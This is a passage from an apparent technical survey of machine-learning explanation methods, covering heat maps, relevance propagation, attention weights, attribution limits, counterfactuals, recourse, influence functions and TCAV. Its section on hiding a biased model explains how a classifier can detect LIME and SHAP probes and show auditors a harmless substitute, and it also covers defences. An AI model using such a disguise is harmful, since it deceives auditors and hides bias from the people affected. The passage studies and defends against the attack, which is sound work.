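4. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces negative totals with 0. The result is L = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ).
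5. It stretches this grid to the size of the image and displays it as a heat map.

Suppose there are two maps, with weights 2 and −1. A cell where their values are 3 and 1 gets 5. A cell where they are 1 and 4 gets −2, which becomes 0. An area can therefore be blank either because it contains evidence against the class or because it contains no evidence.

The networks in the Grad-CAM paper produced grids of only 14 × 14 cells, but the method needs just one forward pass and a partial backward pass. Its maps looked much like occlusion maps, which took far more computation.

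Selvaraju and colleagues also used the maps to draw boxes around objects. For the network's top guess, 56.5% of the results were wrong, compared with 61.1% for boxes based on plain gradients. Both figures include the 30.4% of images in which the network named the wrong object. This test measures whether a map finds the object, but a network may also rely on the surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues report that their own method also highlighted the leaf in a picture of a butterfly.

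### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, started from the output itself and not its rate of change. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and hands it back from layer to layer until it reaches the inputs. The total must stay the same at every layer. In the basic rule, a neuron k with relevance Rₖ passes to each neuron i that feeds it

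Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where a is a neuron's activation and w is the weight of the connection. Each neuron gets a share in proportion to what it contributed. If two neurons contributed 3 and −1 to a neuron with relevance 2, they receive 3 and −1.

Requiring relevance to be conserved does not determine the scores. Bach and colleagues give a rule that conserves relevance but assigns every input the same sign, even inputs that counted against the result. Wang and colleagues note more generally that one prediction cannot fix the values of many unknown scores.

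A small network for the loan rule shows how much the details matter. One hidden neuron computes x + y, and another computes x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative. The output is the first minus the second. At (1,1) the neurons hold 2 and 1, so the output is 1, and their relevances are 2 and −1. The first neuron passes 1 to income and 1 to savings. For the second, we have to decide what to do with the constant −1 in its formula:

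| Treatment of the constant | Income | Savings | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the sharing | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
| Counted as a further input | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both versions conserve relevance. The second gives the same scores as gradient times input, and Wang and colleagues report that a widely used form of LRP equals that product up to a scaling factor. Conserving relevance therefore does not by itself solve the saturation problem.

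### Relevance in transformers

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their attention layers update each token with a weighted average of information, called values, from other tokens. The network calculates new weights for every text. Relevance is hard to distribute because attention multiplies these weights by the values, and both depend on the input.

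*XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and a rescaling step called LayerNorm as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers were unreliable. Its version of LRP treats the attention weights as fixed numbers and sends relevance only through the values. In *AttnLRP* (2024), Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues objected that this leaves out how the network computed the weights. Their rule splits each product's relevance equally between the weight and the value, then uses a linear approximation to trace the weight's share back to the tokens that determined it.

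Achtibat and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing tokens in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and measuring the gap between the effects on the prediction. When the language model LLaMA 2-7b predicted the next word of Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.9, the 2022 version 7.9 and Integrated Gradients 4.1. SmoothGrad scored −2.2, worse than a random ranking, so the visual coherence of its results on photographs did not predict its faithfulness here. The researchers acknowledge that replacing tokens may create off-distribution inputs.

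AttnLRP also takes much less computation than removing inputs. Removing tokens one at a time from a 1,000-token text takes 1,000 runs of the model, and the researchers left Kernel SHAP out of their language-model tests because it required too much computation. A memory-saving version of AttnLRP needs two forward passes and one backward pass regardless of the number of tokens, though it still uses more memory than removal does.

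*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies a weakness in the equal split. Suppose a network multiplies 2 × 3 × 4 to get 24. If it multiplies 2 by 3 first, the inputs' relevances are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they are 12, 6 and 6. The relevances differ only because of the order of multiplication, since the function is the same. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores for either order because it depends only on the function.

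You et al. also found that the 2022 version matched occlusion scores better than AttnLRP did on a text classifier, although AttnLRP does better when many tokens are replaced in sequence. Neither result settles which method is more faithful, since occlusion gives both features a score of 0 for our applicant at (1,1). Researchers are still revising the rules. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier versions failed to conserve relevance because they ignored how transformers encode each token's position. AttnLRP is nonetheless used to score tokens in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026).

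### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights look like a ready-made explanation because the network already computes them and they determine how much of each token's information goes into an average. Many researchers therefore displayed them as heat maps over text.

In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested the practice of treating attention weights as explanations. They compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of removing each word, and found little consistent agreement. They then shuffled the attention weights of trained models, or searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, and often got nearly the same prediction. They argued that if very different weights lead to the same output, it is hard to maintain that the original weights explain it.

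Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that an explanation need not be the only possible one. Suppose a model's output is *a* × income + (1 − *a*) × savings, where *a* is an attention weight. When income and savings are both 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of *a*. If *a* = 1, the model uses only income, and that remains a true description of this step in the computation even though other weights would give the same output. But Jain and Wallace wanted to know what the output depended on, and they are right that the choice of *a* made no difference to it here.

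Later experiments mostly support caution. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the attention weights in trained text classifiers and found that larger weights sometimes had larger effects, but that gradients often predicted those effects better. They concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied only tasks where attention did correlate with feature importance, and concluded from human studies that it was still unsuitable for increasing people's trust and reliance. That finding is about the maps' usefulness, not their faithfulness. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that raw weights are insufficient evidence of causal importance and recommends switching off parts of the network to see what changes.

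Attention weights also call for caution because attention is only one of the routes by which a token can affect the output, and the weights are the same whichever output is being explained. In the Wikipedia test by Achtibat and colleagues, a method that combines attention weights across layers scored −3.5, worse than random. A method that also used gradients scored 9.8, close to AttnLRP's score. Attention weights can evidently contribute to a faithful explanation, but they need to be combined with information about how the output responds to them.

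### Reading a heat map

A bright patch on a gradient map marks a place where a small change would move the score. On a map from Integrated Gradients or LRP, it marks a place to which the method assigned part of the output, given a baseline or a set of sharing rules. None of these maps shows which property of the place the network responded to. If the patch is on a cat's flank, the network may have responded to the stripes, the colour or the texture of the fur.

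Selvaraju and colleagues ran into this problem with a picture that their network labelled "tiger cat". Grad-CAM located the animal but didn't show why the network had predicted that kind of cat. They multiplied the map by a sharper one from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, and the result highlighted the stripes and pointed ears. But guided backpropagation can produce similar pictures even when the network's weights are random, so the visible stripes are weak evidence that the network used them. A more direct test would be to change only the stripes and see whether the label changes, much as the X-ray researchers did when they swapped the laterality markers.

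## What input scores can and cannot show about a model

A loan applicant who sees a high score for income will probably conclude that a higher income would raise the output. An auditor who sees a score of 0 for race will probably conclude that the model ignores race. Both conclusions are about how the model responds to other inputs, while the scores divide up a single output. Researchers have checked such conclusions with proofs and with models in which they planted faults.

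### When scores do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are both complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. Complete scores, as before, add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, such as f₁(income) + f₂(savings), a linear method gives income the same score as it would if f₁ were the whole model.

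The problem arises even in a model f with one feature. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 1, completeness requires that feature's score to be f(1) − f(0).

| Model | Score at 1 | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| 4x − 3x² | 1 | −2 |
| x − x² | 0 | −1 |

The first two models get the same score, but a slight increase in the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The third gets a score of 0 even though its output falls as the input rises. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of clinical trials in which Shapley values close to 0 were misread as meaning that the corresponding eligibility rules had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

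Their main theorem treats the user's question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with income near this applicant, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the scores and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of keeping it when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both are worst-case figures over all the models that fit each hypothesis. For any complete and linear method, and any way of deciding from its scores,

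specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the scores and rejects at random 30% of the time already reaches this limit, with a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7.

The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. A model whose output rises with the feature near the input can therefore have the same score as one whose output falls, and no rule based on the score can distinguish them.

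The theorem does not cover linear models, whose behaviour the scores reveal exactly. It is also a worst-case result, so it does not show how often the scores are misleading in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated one average case, for a family of one-feature polynomials with a randomly drawn coefficient. The sign of the score differed from the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time.

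They also ran experiments on eight datasets, five of them tables (wine, credit approvals, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone) and three of them collections of small images. They trained ten networks on each dataset, took 20 test examples and moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range. They checked whether the scores predicted which direction raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, probably because they measure behaviour near the input. On images, every method did about as well as guessing. But the features there were single pixels, so this result does not settle whether a heat map can pick out the right region.

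A user who can state the question precisely may not need input scores. For example, an auditor might want to know whether changing the ten pixels of a watermark by 5% could change the output by more than 1%. The auditor can run the model on many altered images. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs will detect a sensitivity this large more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For a small enough change to a single feature, the gradient alone gives the right answer.

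### How much an explanation rules out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines what a reader can learn about a model's other outputs from an explanation of one output. Its framework starts with all the models the reader considers possible. Seeing the output eliminates some of them, and seeing the explanation may eliminate more. The paper defines an explanation as informative if it also narrows down the predictions the model could make on other inputs. More exactly, there must be some chance that, on a random sample of inputs, the explanation rules out a pattern of predictions that the output alone left open.

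The scores are informative for the loan rule. Two features that are each high or low allow 16 yes/no rules, and eight of these approve the applicant at (1,1). Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2, with baseline (0,0), leave only the original rule and the stricter lender's rule, which requires both features to be high. The scores therefore show that the model refuses the applicant at (0,0) and treats the applicants at (1,0) and (0,1) alike.

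An explanation may not usefully narrow down what the model could be if the class of possible models is rich enough. Günther and colleagues prove that interventional SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. The SHAP values at an input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep enough tree can give any predictions on a finite sample of inputs that share none, without changing the SHAP values. SHAP values become informative if the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth.

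Gradients are also uninformative for differentiable functions in general, even if their steepness is capped, because a function can bend right next to the input. They become informative if there is also a limit on how fast the slope can change. Collecting explanations for more inputs doesn't help, since the negative results hold for any finite number of inputs.

These results set a high standard, counting an explanation as informative only if it excludes something with certainty. A reader might reasonably think some models more likely than others, but Günther and colleagues leave that case to future work. They cover only tabular data and accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for debugging. For high-stakes uses, they recommend supplementing the explanation with facts about how simple or stable the model is. For example, a lender could disclose the maximum depth of its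 decision tree along with the SHAP values.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proves that an explanation calculated from a model's input and output adds no information for an ideal decision-maker who already sees both and knows how they relate to the outcome. If such an explanation helps real people, it must do so by making information they already have easier to use.

### When methods disagree

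Data scientists often compare several explanations of the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 who regularly used such methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 (84%) had often seen methods disagree. All but one thought that the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures:

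- Feature agreement: the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement: the share that they also put in the same position.
- Sign agreement: the share to which they give the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement: the share with both the same position and the same sign.
- Rank correlation: how similarly they order a chosen set of features.
- Pairwise rank agreement: the share of pairs in that set that they put in the same order.

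They applied these measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods, using records of defendants scored by COMPAS, German loan applications, news sentences and photographs. On the news sentences, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, the rank correlation between LIME and Kernel SHAP was 0.90 when they scored large patches, but the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was only 0.001 when they scored pixels. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023), which compared explanations across many models, found no pair of methods that disagreed strongly on every task and measure.

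One reply is that methods that calculate different quantities should give different results. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct. The results on tabular data support their view. Plain gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, which also measures slopes, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, which also measures contributions. Pairs that mixed the two groups disagreed strongly. Random sampling is unlikely to explain much of the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues used enough samples for the scores to settle.

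Even a linear model can produce this kind of disagreement. Suppose a lender's score is 3 × income + savings, and an applicant is 1 unit above the baseline in income and 5 units above it in savings. The gradients are 3 for income and 1 for savings, but Integrated Gradients gives 3 and 5, which reverses the ranking. Both rankings are right, since an extra unit of income would help this applicant more than an extra unit of savings, but savings contributed more to the score.

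The reply also answers part of the impossibility theorem. A score of 0 for x − x² is correct as a measure of the difference between the output and the baseline output, and the mistake is to read it as a slope. But the reply does not answer Günther and colleagues, because a gradient can give the exact slope at one input without showing anything certain about any other input.

It also assumes that users know which question each method answers. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which one they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7%. Some justified their choice by saying that a method had better theory or was more recent. Others chose the explanation that matched their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility, not faithfulness. Of the 14 who had seen explanations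 disagree in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

Researchers also differ over what to do when explanation methods disagree. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model. According to *Why do explanations fail?* (2024), some researchers take it as a sign that the model is not robust and use it as the starting point for an audit, while others combine several methods into one explanation. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That would reduce confusion for users, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model.

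### Hiding a biased model

When explanation methods disagree, a dishonest lender can also choose which explanation to give. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) applies several counterfactual explanation algorithms to one applicant from an Australian credit dataset. A lender could bring any feature into the explanation by switching between the algorithms.

A lender could also build a model that produces misleading explanations. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, did this by exploiting the off-distribution inputs that LIME and SHAP create when they alter real records. The disguised model had three parts:

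1. A biased model f, which in the COMPAS data predicted high risk for every African-American defendant and low risk for everyone else.
2. A harmless model ψ, which used only an invented feature unrelated to race.
3. A detector, trained to tell real records from altered ones.

The disguised model used the biased model f when the detector classified a record as real, and the harmless model ψ otherwise. Real defendants therefore got the biased prediction, while LIME and SHAP mostly measured the harmless model. For one defendant, the disguise changed LIME's coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0, and the invented feature's coefficient was 0.42. LIME ranked the invented feature first for every defendant in the test data. With a version built to deceive SHAP, race no longer ranked first for 84% of them. That version matched the biased model's predictions for 91% of real defendants, compared with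 100% for the LIME version.

LIME's explanation doesn't tell an auditor how the model treats real defendants. It is arguably correct for the altered records, where the model did ignore race, but nothing in it shows that the model treats real records differently. A simple table of predictions by race would have exposed this model.

The disguise fails if the detector cannot separate real records from altered ones. *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception* (2021) therefore proposes generating more realistic altered records. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) uses outputs that are anomalous for their inputs to detect the attack and correct the explanation. It found SHAP easier to defend than LIME because SHAP's altered records are more realistic. The defence needs realistic records, which can be expensive to collect. *Adversarial attacks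 and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a survey, reports that comparing ordinary explanations with ones restricted to realistic inputs can also reveal a disguised model.

Like conditional Shapley values, realistic sampling cannot separate race from a feature that always accompanies it. These defences also do not help if the lender calculates the explanations itself and releases only the ones it likes.

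### Looking for a fault nobody suspects

An auditor may also be looking for an accidental fault without knowing what it is. Matching the method to the question is then little help, because the auditor doesn't know what to ask. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this situation with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added an artificial cue (a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To test a model, they added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as relying on the cue if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the cue's class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

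Heat maps usually highlighted the tag when it was in the image and the model relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it for normal models, which hardly responded to it. They did not reliably reveal the blur. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps would not alert a user to the fault on images without the cue. The team also tested TCAV, which measures a model's dependence on concepts chosen by the user, and influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on an output. Both required the user to know the cue in advance to choose the right concept or image.

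In a further experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had received a warning about possible spurious cues. The median ratings for the model that relied on a cue were:

| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

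Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model. The explanations may have made the others somewhat suspicious, since people without a warning who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave a normal model a median rating of 4. But a rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from using a faulty model.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to how Adebayo and colleagues had scored the heat maps, because on the measure of how well a map finds a known cue, random maps got 0.965 and an ideal map got 1. Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a classifier to judge from an explanation whether the model relied on a cue. On simple images of shapes, it was right 72–83% of the time with heat maps and 80–89% with influential training examples, where chance was 50%. They concluded that explanations often contain information, invisible to people,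 about a spurious cue. However, their classifier learned from the explanations of 140 other models, half of which relied on the same cue. An auditor who has a single model and does not know what is wrong with it has no such examples.

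## Explaining an output by changing the input or the training data

A refused loan applicant may care less about how much each entry on the form counted than about what would have led to an approval. Input scores don't directly show this. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling the applicant, for example, that the bank refused because their income was £30,000 and would have approved the loan at £45,000. One can also ask which old loan files would have changed the decision if they had been missing from the training data.

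### Searching for a counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues keep the trained model's weights fixed and adjust the input. For a model h, an original input x and a desired output y′, a program looks for the x′ that minimises

λ × (h(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the desired output, and d penalises distance from the original input. The program solves this for a small λ, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′.

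We can try this on the smooth version of the loan rule, where the output is income + savings − income × savings. The applicant is at (0,0), the desired output is 1, and d is the sum of the changes. With λ = 1, the best answer raises income to 0.5. With λ = 10, it raises both income and the output to 0.95. Raising savings instead is equally good, so the program's answer depends on where its search starts. Wachter and colleagues start from several random points and keep the best result, but note that the other results can serve as alternatives.

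The choice of distance also affects the answer. Suppose the lender approves any score of at least 0.75. Two changes from (0,0) reach exactly that score:

| Change | Sum of changes | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|
| Income to 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| Income and savings to 0.5 each | 1 | 0.5 |

Measuring distance as the sum of squared changes favours small changes to several features, while the sum of absolute changes favours one larger change, which is easier to communicate. Wachter and colleagues recommend absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature varies in the data. A feature that varies widely can then change more while adding the same distance.

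They use a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, the LSAT, to show what can go wrong. With squared distance, the search gave race values such as 0.3 and −1.0, although the data contain only 0 and 1. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search moved one student's earlier grade average to −1.6 and another's to 8.4. With the recommended distance, the grade averages did not change, and a typical result was that a student would have had an average prediction if their LSAT score had been 34. In a second test, on diabetes risk, they also kept every variable within the range of the training data. This rules out impossible single values, but the search can still return a combination that no real person has.

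### Choosing among valid counterfactuals

In the original loan rule, the applicant at (0,0) has two routes to approval that each change one feature. The applicant at (1,1) would lose approval only if both features changed. For the stricter lender, who requires both high income and high savings, the pattern is reversed:

| | Original rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change to approval from (0,0) | income or savings | income and savings |
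| Smallest change to refusal from (1,1) | income and savings | income or savings |
| Shapley values at (1,1), baseline (0,0) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |

The counterfactuals distinguish two rules that have the same Shapley values, without needing a baseline. For the applicant at (1,1), the smallest change determines the whole original rule. If refusal requires both features to change, the model must approve (1,0) and (0,1) and refuse (0,0). This inference holds only if the search has found the smallest change.

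At (0,0), one counterfactual reveals much less about the rule. "With a high income, you would have been approved" is true of both the original rule and a model that ignores savings. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn against treating a feature as irrelevant because a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. In their law school example, the counterfactuals for black students changed race to white and raised the exam score, which is evidence that those predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, which doesn't show whether their predictions depended on it.

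Someone therefore has to decide which counterfactuals to report. An applicant who is told only that a higher income would have changed the decision might retrain for a new career when she could have sold a car and put the money into savings. The model has no information about which would be easier for her. Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several varied counterfactuals and considering which features a person can change.

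Researchers often choose counterfactual explanations by formula, using measures such as distance or the number of changes. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) points out that these measures have rarely been checked with users. It reports a pilot with 20 people and a two-day study in which 41 people faced realistic credit applications, then proposes a two-stage model of how people choose, based on whether a change is acceptable and on a weighted distance.

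### When the explanation becomes advice

*Algorithmic recourse* means telling people, such as loan applicants, what they can do to get a better decision. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, this advice must describe a change the person can actually make, and the lender must still respond to that change with a better decision when the person reapplies.

Features often affect each other. Suppose the stricter lender refuses an applicant with low income and high savings. The counterfactual is the same applicant with a high income. If she spends her savings on a degree to get that income, the lender refuses her again because her savings are now low. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal links, partly because accurate causal models are hard to build. They also wanted to help people find errors in their records, and for that use it is sensible to treat features as independent, since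 a mistyped income does not alter the savings entry.

Some changes improve the score without improving what the score is meant to predict. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score. The applicant is no more likely to repay. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, compare three methods that treat these problems differently:

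| Method | What it looks for | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | the nearest input | the model accepts it |
| Causal recourse | the cheapest action | the model will probably accept the person afterwards |
| Improvement-focused causal recourse | the cheapest action | the person will probably become qualified |

Both causal methods use a causal model to work out how changing one feature affects the others, but only the last requires a real improvement.

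The difference matters most when the lender or employer retrains the model. König and colleagues describe a company that screens software engineers by their degrees and their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A degree makes people better engineers, whereas GitHub activity is mostly a result of already being skilled. If the company advises rejected applicants to be more active, many will use tools that post automatic updates. Activity will then no longer indicate skill, so the retrained model will stop using it as a sign of skill, and the applicants who followed the advice will be rejected again.

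König and colleagues simulated this with several artificial datasets and one based on real college admissions data. In the college setting, acceptance among people who followed the advice fell by nearly 80% after retraining, for both counterfactual explanations and ordinary causal recourse. With improvement-focused recourse, acceptance stayed the same in every setting. But they had designed the simulations so that changing a mere result of being qualified always took less effort than changing a cause. The 80% drop therefore shows how badly advice can fail, but isn't an estimate of how often it does.

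Even advice to make a real improvement can fail. In an example constructed by König and colleagues, the model accepts degree holders because 55% of them are qualified and the threshold is 50%. It rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom lack autonomy. If these people get degrees, only about 18% of them become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the new training data, the qualified share of degree holders falls to about 43%, and the retrained model rejects all degree holders. König and colleagues prove that improvement-focused advice avoids this under certain assumptions, for example if the hidden influences on a person's qualification change before the person reapplies. They still recommend that institutions advise only changes that make people better qualified.

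Avasarala and colleagues instead change how the institution trains its model. For linear models, they alternate between predicting how people will respond to advice and retraining the model on those predicted responses. If the responses are weak enough, the process settles on a model that further retraining doesn't change. Like improvement-focused recourse, the method requires knowing how the features cause one another, which institutions seldom know fully.

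### Tracing an output to training examples

Researchers can also run a counterfactual test on the training data by removing an example, retraining the model and checking whether the output changes. Testing every example this way would require a separate training run for each. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts a method from statistics to estimate the result without retraining.

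Suppose a model predicts repayment by averaging the outcomes in ten old files. Eight borrowers repaid (1) and two did not (0), so the prediction is 0.8. Removing one unpaid file raises the average to 8/9, or about 0.889. An influence function estimates this result by calculating how fast the average would change if that file counted very slightly less, then extending that rate to complete removal, which gives 0.88. For removing both unpaid files, it gives 0.96, while the true average is 1, because the straight-line estimate gets worse as more data is removed.

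For a model with many parameters, the estimated change in the loss (the measure of error used in training) on a test case z′ after removing example z is

(1/n) × ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the parameters. H, the Hessian, measures the curvature of the average training loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹ converts the removed example's gradient into an estimate of how far the parameters would move. The gradient for z′ then converts that movement into a change in the loss on the test case. According to *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

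This works well for models such as linear regression, whose training loss has a single lowest point. Neural networks usually violate the assumptions, because developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum and H may have no usable inverse. For a model with a billion parameters, H would have a billion billion entries. The simplest approximation ignores H and compares gradients. Others, such as EK-FAC, estimate H layer by layer, and many methods compress the gradients to save space.

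Removing one example at a time has the same weakness as occlusion. If either of two old files is enough to teach the model a pattern, removing only one changes nothing. Removing groups of examples avoids this but makes the straight-line estimate less reliable. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) added a correction for curvature, which brought the estimates closer to the true effects in linear models.

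### What retraining shows

Researchers can test these estimates by removing random parts of the training data, retraining the model, and correlating the predicted losses with the real ones. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) did this in *MAGIC* for an image classifier with 1% of the data removed. Their method reached a correlation of 0.96, while existing methods reached only 0.25. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B, their method reached 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

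MAGIC treats the weight of each training example as an adjustable number and calculates the gradient of the output with respect to it, working backwards through every step of training. It doesn't need to approximate H, so the remaining error comes from the straight-line estimate and grows as more data is removed. It also requires a fixed starting point and order of examples, so it predicts how this particular model would have changed, whereas earlier methods predict the average over many possible training runs. Its main drawback is the computation it needs, about three to five training runs for each output. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by combining several outputs in one backward pass, and reports a test on a language model with 92 million parameters.

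The true effect of a single passage in a large dataset may be tiny. Speck and Shepard (2026) measured it in *Learned, Then Lost* by training 32 small language models that differed only in their random seeds and in one row of one batch early in training. Fifty steps later, the models that had seen a passage predicted it slightly better in all eight pairs of runs, for each of two passages. By the end of training, the difference was no longer detectable. The test was sensitive enough to show that the effect had faded for one passage, but for the other it could have missed an effect as large as the original one.

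### Facts and grammar in language models

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the training sentences that contain a fact or grammatical pattern a language model has learned. They trained models with and without those sentences, and kept the test cases that only the model trained with them got right. They then counted how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential contained the fact or pattern. The best method reached 86% for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30% for words like "himself", where a keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the best results were 35% and 26% on two datasets.

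Some of these apparent misses may be real influences. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Sindlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested such sentences by retraining from the same starting weights with the data in the same order. Removing the most influential ones reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences did. A model's knowledge of a fact also seems to depend on more than the sentences that state it. Removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, and for a fact about Paris and France, many of the top-ranked sentences would mention only one of the two.

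In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts so that only known documents could be their source. Some methods still failed badly as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50. The share of the right documents found by TRAK, which compresses gradients, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, while the share found by EK-FAC fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Keyword search did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

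Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to saturation, which also affects gradient maps. If a model predicts a word with probability p, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p. As the model learns a fact better, the words that state it therefore contribute less to the gradient, and the rest of the document outweighs them. Using a loss without that factor and counting only the highest-scoring words raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one test, the simplest method's score rose from 0.01 to 1.00.

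Influence estimates now extend to much larger models than these tests. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but checked them against a mathematical stand-in for retraining. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reached a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples by storing each gradient in a heavily compressed form. It did not cover the far larger body of text used in pretraining, the model's initial training. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) estimates the influence of pretraining data by learning small adjustments to a model's activations that imitate training on different subsets of that data. On models with up to 1.38 billion parameters, its estimates matched the effects of changing the data better than those of existing methods, and took less than a twelfth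 of the time.

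## Explaining a network through its internal features

A language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas will probably answer "Austin". That answer depends on Texas, but methods that score the words of the question can't show this, because "Texas" isn't one of them. Scoring individual pixels in a photograph presents a similar problem, because stripes are a pattern across many pixels. Researchers therefore began to look for explanations in a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a particular input.

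### Concepts as directions in a layer

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The user picks a concept, such as "striped", and a class, such as "zebra", and the method estimates whether the concept counts towards the class:

1. The user collects photographs of striped things and some random photographs. In one test, 30 per concept were enough.
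2. A program runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer.
3. It trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.
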